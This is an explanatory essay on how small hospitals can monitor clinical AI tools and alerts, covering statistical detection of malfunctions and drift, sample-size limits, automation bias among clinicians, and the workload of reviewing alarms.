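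An alert that stops firing is the hardest failure to notice because the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who needs no alert. A false alert interrupts someone who can often see that it's wrong. To notice a missing alert, a doctor has to remember that it exists and that the patient qualifies for it, so doctors who rely on the alert to remind them are unlikely to notice when it stops.

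Hospitals nevertheless depend mostly on their users to find faults. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced a malfunction, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six from reviewing reports on the alerts' performance. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached a user. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so we can't infer from the survey how common the problem is across hospitals.

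A larger collection has the same pattern. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a 2018 classification by Wright, Ai and colleagues, analysed 68 cases from 14 American sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and reviews of alert counts revealed 17. The second number is probably higher than in normal practice because the researchers themselves searched the alert counts of several organisations. Alerts fired when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18. Failures to fire may be more common than this, since the collection includes only faults that somebody found.

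In one of the 68 cases, a hospital used an outside service to advise doctors on whether a scan was appropriate. A connection failed, and no advice appeared for four days. Nobody complained, but an automated monitor caught the fault because the alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to none.

Eight of the 14 sites were academic medical centres, four were large health systems and only two were community hospitals. We don't know how long a similar fault would last at a hospital with 25 beds. It would have fewer rules to maintain, but also fewer people who might happen to notice a broken one.

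### How software monitors alert counts

The simplest automated check is a control chart, for which the software calculates an alert's average monthly count over a stable period and sets limits around it. If the average is c, chance alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about √c, so the usual limits are c ± 3√c. For an alert that averages 100 a month, the software would flag any month with a count below 70 or above 130. Extra rules catch smaller but persistent changes by flagging two months out of three that are more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, or eight months in a row on one side.

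Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried such charts on five years of data from a 576-bed hospital in Oregon that used Epic's record system. An expert looked at graphs of 226 alert rules, which together covered 8,300 months of activity, and picked out 21 that looked odd. The team found that four were malfunctions and eight were expected changes. It could not explain the other nine, even after searching the records and talking to analysts and clinicians.

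Neither analysts nor users had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions. One affected a flu vaccination alert that somebody had to switch on each season. In two seasons, the analyst who normally did this was on leave. Another alert, which applied to a single clinic, stopped firing because the hospital had discontinued that clinic's entry in the scheduling and billing system.

The control charts worked on 154 of the rules, as the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. They flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked from that group. Kassakian and colleagues therefore report a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%. Both figures measure agreement with the expert's judgement, and most of the expert's picks were not confirmed malfunctions. The paper describes chart signals for three of the four confirmed faults, so confirmed faults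 account for about one in twenty flags. The true share could be higher, because some of the unexplained cases may have been real and nobody investigated the other 44 flags.

This is partly encouraging for a small hospital, because the charts need only a log and some arithmetic. But the investigation needed a clinical decision support analyst, pharmacy specialists and people who knew the history of the record system, and a small hospital may have none of them.

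Control charts also work less well on small counts. If an alert averages nine a month, the lower limit is 9 − 3√9, or zero, so the count can't fall below it even if the alert stops completely. The two-out-of-three rule would catch the failure after two months without an alert. At an average of four a month, the line two standard deviations below the mean is also at zero, and the standard rules would take eight months to detect the failure. A test designed for rare events would do better, provided somebody knows to choose it, because at that average there is less than a 2% chance of a month without an alert by luck.

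Changepoint models are a more flexible way to monitor counts than comparing each month with fixed limits. A changepoint model looks for the date that best divides the record into two periods with different rates. A simple version assumes that alerts arrive at random at one average rate before the change and another after it. For each possible date, it calculates how much better two rates fit the data than one, and reports a change if the improvement is too large to be luck. Many such models examine a finished record, but *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, describes a version that scores each new count as it arrives.

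No single statistical model is best for every fault. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) compared six models on four alerts with known malfunctions at Brigham and Women's. Three were changepoint models, which assume a fixed rate between changes or split the record repeatedly. A fourth forecasts each count from recent ones, and a fifth removes seasonal patterns and looks for outliers. These five detected the anomalies in the lead alert and in an alert for pneumococcal vaccination. The sixth, which compares medians to limit the effect of a few extreme days, detected the slow decline in the amiodarone alert. A hospital that bought a product with only one of these methods could easily miss a fault that another would catch. Because the researchers knew where the faults were, the comparison is a better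 guide to what the models can find than to how many false alarms they would raise in daily use.

To catch slow declines, a hospital can also use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The software adds up each month's shortfall below the expected count, minus a small allowance for chance, and signals when the total crosses a limit. Suppose an alert that used to fire 100 times a month now fires 90 times. A typical month is still well within the control chart's limits, but with an allowance of five, the CUSUM total grows by about five a month and would pass a limit of 40 after about eight months. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* adapts this method to find general practices whose prescribing has changed relative to other practices. Because practices are compared with their peers, a change that affects everyone, such as a new national guideline, doesn't make one practice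 look faulty.

All these methods look for change, so they can't find an alert that never worked. In the 2018 classification by Wright and colleagues, 37 of the 68 alerts were faulty from the day they went live. In 17 cases, including some of those 37, the alert fired at the right times but displayed the wrong text, suggested the wrong action or slowed the system down, so the number of times it fired would have looked normal. A hospital can catch many of these faults by testing each alert on made-up patients before launch and after every upgrade, which takes patience but little statistical skill.

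An AI model can also start flagging less suitable patients while the number of alerts stays the same, a failure that's rarer with simple rules. For example, a sepsis model that used to flag 40 patients a month may still flag 40, but a different and less suitable group. Software that tracks only the number of alerts can't detect this change.

### How software tests for input drift

Dolin and colleagues start by comparing current patients with earlier ones. They distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs come to imply a different outcome. For example, if a new guideline leads doctors to diagnose sepsis in patients they would previously have treated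 for a simple infection, the model's inputs may look the same even though the right answers have changed.

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would make two groups look this different. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one measurement, such as age, and calculates the share of patients in each group who fall below each possible value. Its result is the largest gap between the two groups' shares. If 30% of last year's patients were under 60 but only 15% of this year's are, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. If no other age has a larger gap, the software checks how likely it is that chance alone would produce one that large with so few patients.

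Input tests suit a small site better than performance tests in one way, because they can use data from every patient and don't depend on the few who develop sepsis. Some faults are also large enough to detect from a few patients. For example, if an update changes the units for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, every value becomes about 88 times larger, and a test could detect the change in a day.

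Subtler changes are harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues note that tests on many inputs at once need larger samples and can have little statistical power. A chest X-ray monitor tested at Massachusetts General Hospital best illustrates the further question of whether a change matters.

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a drift monitor on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from July 2019 to June 2021, which includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The monitor combines three kinds of information: facts recorded with the scan, the appearance of the image, and the AI model's outputs. Every day it compares studies from the last 30 days with those from October to December 2019 and produces one number for how much they differ. The team set the threshold without examples of drift, as a hospital would have to. The number rose sharply in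 mid-March 2020 and stayed high until the end of the study.

The effect on accuracy varied with what the model was detecting. For enlarged hearts, performance was within its usual range in 71% of the 30-day windows when the drift score was below the threshold, but in only 5% when it was above. For fluid in the lungs, the figure barely changed, from 85% to 81%. Detection of lung opacity improved from May 2020. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a "sensitive but not specific" sign of a change in performance. A high score is therefore a good reason to check the model, but does not by itself justify switching it off.

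The change in the study was a pandemic, which is extreme, and a monitor that detects one may not detect the effect of a new scanner. The hospital was also large, with almost 3,800 chest X-ray studies a month. A hospital that does 300 a month would need more than a year to collect as many as the monitor had in each 30-day window. It could use a smaller sample, which would make the score noisier, or a longer window, which would delay the warning.

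In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to separate harmful changes in a model's input data from harmless ones. Their method produces many slightly different versions of the model's final layer, all consistent with what the model learned in training. On familiar patients, these versions disagree with the main model at a known rate. If they disagree much more often on new patients, the software raises an alarm, because the model is probably working on cases for which its training gave it little guidance. Changes in the inputs that don't increase disagreement in this way don't trigger an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method works under certain assumptions about how the data have changed, and they tested it on data that included hospital patients' records. However, the developer has to train the model in a particular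 way from the start, so a hospital that buys a closed product can't add the monitor later.

Concept drift remains a problem for every method of this kind. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, point out that standard drift tests fail when the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome has changed. Better statistics can't solve this, because if the patients look the same and the model hasn't changed, its outputs will look the same, and the data won't show the problem until the true outcomes arrive.

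### Waiting for outcomes

How soon a site can check a prediction depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts death within 14 days, a task tested by Nguyen and colleagues, a hospital can score the prediction after two weeks. If it predicts that cancer will return within five years, the hospital may have to wait five years. With sepsis, staff may know the diagnosis within days, but the billing codes that feed a dashboard may take weeks to settle. In the meantime, the dashboard's latest accuracy figure shows how the model performed some time ago.

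Outcome data can also be incomplete. Staff can calculate the positive predictive value by checking only the patients the model flagged. To calculate sensitivity, they also have to find the septic patients it didn't flag, who could be anywhere in the hospital.

A small hospital then has to wait for enough cases. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a sepsis model normally catches 80% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if that share has fallen. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

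n = [z_a·√(p0(1−p0)) + z_b·√(p1(1−p1))]² / (p0−p1)²

Here p0 is the normal sensitivity and p1 the reduced one. The values z_a = 1.645 and z_b = 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The formula comes from where the hospital must set its alarm line. With n cases, the measured sensitivity varies around the true value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). To keep false alarms to 5%, the line must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the normal sensitivity, p0. To catch 80% of real drops in sensitivity, it must also be at least 0.84 standard deviations above the reduced sensitivity, p1. The gap between p0 and p1 must therefore be at least the sum of these two margins, and solving for n gives the formula.

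To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the hospital needs about 29 cases. A model whose sensitivity was still 80% would miss about six of them. The hospital would raise the alarm at ten or more misses. That would happen about 5% of the time if sensitivity had not changed, and about 79% of the time if it had fallen to 60%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 109 cases. The required number grows with the square of the precision, so a fall half as large takes almost four times as many cases to detect.

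| Confirmed cases a month | Time to detect a fall to 60% (29 cases) | Time to detect a fall to 70% (109 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 (a large health system) | About a week | Under a month |
| 5 (a small hospital) | 6 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 (a group with a tenth of the small hospital's cases) | Almost 5 years | 18 years |

The last row could stand for patients who don't speak English, or the very old. By the time the small hospital could detect a fall from 80% to 70% among all its patients, the model would have missed about 11 more septic patients than if it had stayed at 80%. Detecting the same fall in the smaller group would take 18 years, and by then the hospital would almost certainly have replaced the model.

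Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if the hospital knows that the normal sensitivity is 80% and treats any fall as worth an alarm. If it has to estimate the normal sensitivity from its own patients, it needs about 231 cases before the change and another 231 after it. If it tolerates a drop of five percentage points, it has to tell a sensitivity of 70% from one of 75%, which takes about 483 cases, or eight years at five a month.

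Some serious problems show up much faster. If false alarms increase so that the share of correct warnings falls from one in four to one in ten, a hospital can detect the change after about 42 warnings, which takes about a month at 40 warnings a month. It takes much longer to detect that the model is missing more patients, which is usually the more dangerous fault.

### Why a quiet dashboard means little

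Few vendors would sell a tool that showed no results for 22 months, so suppose the small hospital tests its model every quarter, on 15 new cases each time. To keep false alarms below 5%, it has to set the alarm at seven or more misses. Each test then has only a 13% chance of raising an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 70%, and only a 39% chance if it has fallen to 60%.

So the absence of an alarm should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose the hospital thought there was a 20% chance that sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 70%, and that otherwise it hadn't changed. After a quarter without an alarm, the chance of a fall is still 18%. A green light looks the same whether the software had 15 cases or 1,500. It would be more honest to show how large a fall the test could have detected, but many of the panels at a small hospital would then have to show that it could have detected almost none.

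Testing more often increases the chance of a false alarm. If a site runs 12 monthly tests, each using new cases and each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If each test reuses the earlier cases, the figure is lower but still well above 5%. A dashboard that tests several measures for several groups of patients adds many more chances of a false alarm, and someone has to investigate every alarm.

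A hospital can correct for this by making each test stricter. The simplest way to keep the total risk at 5% over 12 tests is to allow each test a twelfth of that risk. But the hospital then needs about 208 cases instead of 109 to detect the fall to 70%, which at five a month takes almost three and a half years. Statisticians have developed more efficient methods for repeated testing, some of which Dolin and colleagues recommend. These methods reduce the number of extra cases needed, but 15 cases still provide less information than 109.

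### Pooling data and reviewing samples

As supporters of monitoring rightly point out, small hospitals don't have to test alone. If 25 hospitals with five cases a month each pooled their results, perhaps through federated monitoring, they would have 125 cases a month and could detect a fall to 70% in under a month. A group with a tenth of all cases would have 12 or 13 a month, so detection for that group would take about nine months instead of 18 years.

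Pooling works best when the cause is common to all the sites, such as a poor update from the vendor, and can miss a problem at only one site. If the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% at one of the 25 hospitals, the pooled figure falls only to 78.4%, which is easy to mistake for chance. Many of the documented alert failures were local, with causes such as a changed drug code, a discontinued department or an analyst on leave. Pooled data do give each hospital a firmer estimate of normal performance to compare itself with, but each hospital still has to collect its own cases.

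Local faults of this sort often change the alert count or the inputs, so the simpler tests have some chance of catching them. A small hospital could reasonably monitor counts and inputs itself and leave most accuracy testing to a larger group. This arrangement could miss a local fault that makes the model less accurate but has little effect on the alert count or the inputs.

The other common suggestion is to review a sample of outputs. This works well when there are plenty of outputs and the only shortage is of time to check them. For example, if 5% of the notes drafted by a clinic's software normally contain a serious error, the clinic would need to review about 150 notes to detect a rise to 10%. Even a small clinic produces that many quickly, so the limit is how much time a doctor has to compare notes with recordings. Another AI could do some of this checking, if its judgements prove reliable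 enough.

Sampling is much less useful for sepsis. Careful chart review can find cases that the billing codes missed, and it can give an answer sooner. But if only five patients a month have sepsis, there are at most five cases to find, however many charts are reviewed.

Sampling also requires something to compare the outputs with, and automation can remove it. At present, radiologists read most chest X-rays whether or not an AI has looked at them first, so auditors can use their reports for free. Merkow and colleagues relied on such reports to measure their model's accuracy, using a language model to extract the findings from each one. In autonomous chest X-ray reporting, the software issues the final report on scans it considers normal and no radiologist reads them, so routine care no longer provides a second opinion on those scans. If the software misses a tumour, the hospital may find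 out only when the patient comes back with symptoms, or never if the patient goes elsewhere.

A clinic can restore the comparison by paying a radiologist to re-read some of the cleared scans, but misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. If the radiologist re-reads 300 and finds no mistakes, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the software misses something in fewer than 1% of the scans it clears. If the software clears 200 scans a month and the radiologist re-reads one in ten, reaching 300 will take 15 months, and the result would still be compatible with almost two scans a month with a missed finding.

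## Whether the person left in charge notices when the tool is wrong

Monitoring software at a small hospital will miss many faults, so the hospital relies on its staff to notice some of them. Automation bias can cause staff to make two kinds of error. A technician makes an error of commission by switching off a working sepsis model because the dashboard wrongly shows a fall in accuracy. It is an error of omission if the model starts to miss more septic patients and the technician doesn't think to check because the dashboard is still green.

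Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing prompts anyone to check. A green dashboard may also make people less likely to notice or report a problem themselves. A nurse who sees the model miss three septic patients in one month might normally mention it to someone, but if she knows the hospital has software to monitor the model, she may assume somebody already knows.

### Early experiments in flight simulators

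The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying how people use automated aids in aircraft cockpits. In one of their experiments, 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, the students who had it did far worse than those who had only the instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

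*Automation*, a report from the same line of research, compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid. It found that the aid itself caused omissions beyond those due to ordinary inattention. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, which is the usual trade-off with these tools.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that hadn't been there. So a hospital investigating a missed fault should be cautious about a technician's sincere memory of having checked.

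In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both errors mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. An IT technician in a small hospital normally works in much the same conditions, looking after the dashboard along with the printers, the passwords and the phones.

### Physicians who received wrong advice from ChatGPT

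The most direct recent test of whether AI training protects people from automation bias is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

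Half of the physicians had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
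| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The drop in scores on the three altered cases was probably larger than these averages show. If the planted errors lowered scores only in those cases, the drop was about 28 points.

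The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune. It can't show whether the training helped, because they had all taken it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, makes this point and calls the result a signal that needs further testing.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the more basic objection that the trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistake in a textbook, or gets bad advice from a senior colleague, will also make worse diagnoses. Both groups in the trial got their advice from ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the physicians trusted it more because it came from a machine. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so the gap could come partly from correct advice helping one group, and not only from wrong advice harming the other.

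A trial with five groups could separate these explanations. One group would get no advice. Two would get advice from an AI, correct for one group and incorrect for the other, and two would get the same advice under the name of a human colleague. If wrong advice caused more errors when physicians thought it came from an AI, the extra errors would be automation bias in the strict sense. The researchers should also record each physician's diagnosis before showing the advice. They could then use a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, and count the cases in which someone was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

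One experiment has already done part of this. According to Sánchez, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The objection therefore looks at least partly right, though it applies less well to omissions, because the simulator studies compared people with an aid to people without one.

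A hospital's choice of remedy should depend on whether doctors trust AI more than they trust colleagues, even though the harm to a misdiagnosed patient is the same either way. A course on the limits of AI might fix much of the problem if physicians had a special faith in machines. But if they tend to follow any plausible advice that they can't easily check, they need a way to check it.

### Physicians who saw evidence against the AI

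Someone who oversees an AI system for months has an advantage over the physicians in the ChatGPT trial, because outcomes come in that may show the system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested a total of 223 physicians in two online experiments to see whether they use such evidence.

In the first, 105 physicians treated a series of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Immediately after deciding whether to treat each patient, the physicians found out whether that patient had recovered.

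The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the recovery rates with and without the drug differed by 50 percentage points.

Their own choices made the mistake harder to see. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough mental count of recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To find the error, the physician had to compare recoveries among only the patients in each group who had received the drug.

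The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, when the right answer was zero. On average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated patients with.

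The same thing could happen with a sepsis model. If nurses watch flagged patients more closely, they will probably find more of the sepsis among them, and the model will look better than it is. Software can easily calculate the comparison that the physicians failed to make, but someone has to know to ask for it.

Vinas and colleagues rightly warn against applying their results directly to clinical practice. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease and weren't told whether the AI had been validated, so deferring to it may have been reasonable. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels that weren't explicitly from an AI. This is another reason to think the problem isn't specific to AI.

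### Whether expertise protects

If experts reliably caught an AI's mistakes and novices didn't, a small organisation would have a strong reason to find an expert. Studies of radiologists are the best evidence on this, because researchers can show the same images to people with different amounts of experience.

In the best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a real commercial product that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries, on brain scans. Nine radiologists, three at each of three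 levels of experience, read 20 scans with and without it. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

Unlike the two studies above, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on what happens when software misses something. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed.

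| Study | The AI's mistake | Least experienced | Most experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category | 20% correct when the AI was wrong, 80% when it was right | 46% correct when the AI was wrong, 82% when it was right |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarm | Rated 63% of the falsely flagged vessels as certainly normal without AI, 23% with it | Rated 63% as certainly normal both times |
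| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | Not compared | Found 71% of these cancers without AI, 39% with it |

Experience clearly helped against wrong suggestions and false alarms, although even the best readers in the Dratsch study got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong. It seems to have helped much less against misses. The readers in the Taib study were specialists, but with the AI they still found far fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked. On normal scans with a false alarm, they did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

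The order of the sessions may explain part of the Taib result. The session with AI always came second, and by then the readers may have become more reluctant to call any patient back. With the AI, they were less likely to do so both when the software had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. Their eye movements changed in the direction expected from automation bias, but only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers.

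All three studies were small and contained many more AI errors than a working product would make. They are good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to these errors, but poor evidence of how often patients would be harmed.

Studies outside radiology suggest that both knowledge and motivation matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. A hospital technician who oversees a sepsis model falls between these two groups, with a stake in the result but little knowledge of sepsis.

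A person who knows the right answer may still act on the tool's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, looked at breast images that came with a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the correct category, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate. The opposite, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Two radiologists in the Kim study gave one reason for such behaviour, saying they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings even if they doubted them, because of the possible legal consequences.

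People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared American military cadets with the general public, found that both groups were more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. According to Medical Economics, this distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Experts may therefore be better than novices at dismissing false alarms partly because they dismiss more alarms of every kind. An overseer who gets too many alerts may learn to do the same.

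### When a weak reviewer still does better with the tool

An inexperienced person may still do better with automation than without it. In the aneurysm study, the three least experienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. With the software, they correctly cleared 66% of healthy patients, down from 81%, though with so few radiologists this drop could be chance. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for false alarms, up from 9. Most hospitals would probably accept some unnecessary scans in exchange for finding the other 31% of the aneurysms, which can be fatal if they burst.

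In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes a similar result from July 2026, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. This matters for places that have no specialist.

The largest trial is more reassuring about omissions than the small experiments are. It randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds. There were slightly fewer, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76,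 a difference that could be chance. So radiologists can be worse at finding the cancers that an AI misses and still find more cancers overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) shows how this can happen, reporting that radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. The same habit would be harmful if the cancer were outside those areas.

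The benefit is less certain when advice is hard to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians working on difficult written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when it points to something a doctor can quickly inspect, such as a spot on an image. Checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation, but the explanation fits an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort.

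Some dashboard alerts are easier to check than others. If an alert shows that a sepsis model has sent no warnings for four days, a technician can check this in minutes by opening the log. A technician who sees that a drift score has crossed its limit would have to find out what changed and whether it affected any patients. A small organisation will therefore get more from a tool whose alerts list the affected records and the date of the change than from one that shows a single score.

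### Training, nudges and other remedies

Training has done more to stop people following an automated tool's wrong instructions than to help them notice problems it fails to report. In a flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong directives but were just as likely to miss events that the automation didn't report, which makes sense, because learning to doubt a tool's messages doesn't help when there is no message.

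Adding a second person didn't help either. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A small hospital may therefore gain very little by asking two staff to watch the same green dashboard.

Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but feeling responsible may make people more careful, or careful people may tend to feel responsible. Either way, naming someone as the "AI lead" in a policy document probably won't make that person more vigilant.

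*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, registers a randomised trial with ChatGPT-5.1 as a follow-up to the earlier ChatGPT trial. It tests a nudge, a small change in how physicians see the advice. The nudge combines a baseline accuracy figure, meant to anchor physicians' expectations, with a second element that varies from case to case. The registration gives the design but no results, so hospitals can't use it to judge whether the nudge works. Even if it does, it would mainly reduce errors of commission, because it accompanies advice that the physician can see.

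Explanations from the AI are a less promising remedy. Sánchez warns that an explanation produced after the fact can increase trust without helping a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's, and write down every disagreement. After a year, the notes would show where the tool fails in that department. A small hospital could adapt this cheaply. Once a month, before anyone opened the dashboard, a nurse could list the septic patients who got no warning. This check wouldn't need an alert to start it.

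Developers can also reduce omissions by making a tool more sensitive. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib's team recommended that vendors focus on avoiding misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms. The team also warned against adding more prompts. Readers spent 25 seconds on a case with no prompts and 34 seconds on a case with four or more.

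### From single decisions to months of monitoring

Most of these experiments tested one decision at a time, usually over an hour or two, with people who knew researchers were watching. Someone who oversees a dashboard may see nothing wrong for months. They usually have days to respond and can call the vendor or a colleague, so errors of commission should be easier to avoid than they were for a doctor with 75 minutes and six cases.

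Omissions may get worse over time, because people get feedback on false alarms but not on unnoticed misses. A technician who investigates a false alarm learns that the tool can be wrong. If the tool misses a fault and nobody else notices, the technician has another month without alerts as a reason to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make errors, even though it was performing within its expected limits. An overseer could easily end up doubting valid alerts while still assuming too readily that no alert means no fault.

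We also can't tell from the experiments how much a green dashboard reduces ward staff's attention. If it reduces it enough, a weak monitor could leave a hospital worse off than no monitor. Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and staff without a dashboard would have a 30% chance of noticing within three months. A quarterly test on 15 cases has a 13% chance of detecting that fall. If the dashboard had no effect on the staff, the chance that either the test or the staff would catch the problem would be 39%. But if it made the staff half as likely to notice, roughly the reduction in the Taib study, the combined chance would be only 26%, lower than the staff's 30% chance without a dashboard.

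With the same assumptions, the dashboard has to catch at least 18% of such faults to make up for the staff being less watchful. It easily does so when the fault is bigger. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the quarterly test detects the fault 39% of the time, and the combined chance that the test or the staff will catch it is 48%. If the alert stops completely, the software will catch almost every case, so it hardly matters whether the staff have relaxed. The danger is greatest with moderate declines in accuracy, and a small hospital should tell its nurses that the dashboard will probably miss these.

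## Whether a small staff can keep up with the alarms

A hospital can make its monitor more sensitive so that it misses fewer faults, but staff then have more alarms to check. In an invented example, a monitor checks 1,000 clinical notes drafted by an AI system each week, and 10 of them are wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the wrong notes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). It raises about 58 alarms a week, 9 for wrong notes and almost 50 for correct ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of its alarms are right (its positive predictive value).

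A large hospital could check all 58 alarms and find 9 errors. A reviewer at a small hospital who has time for 20 will find about 3. If the small hospital chooses a stricter setting, with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the monitor raises about 16 alarms and the reviewer can check them all. The reviewer then finds 6 errors, about twice as many as before, even though the monitor detects fewer.

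| Alarms the staff can check each week | Errors found, sensitive setting | Errors found, strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 40 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 60 | 9 | 6 |

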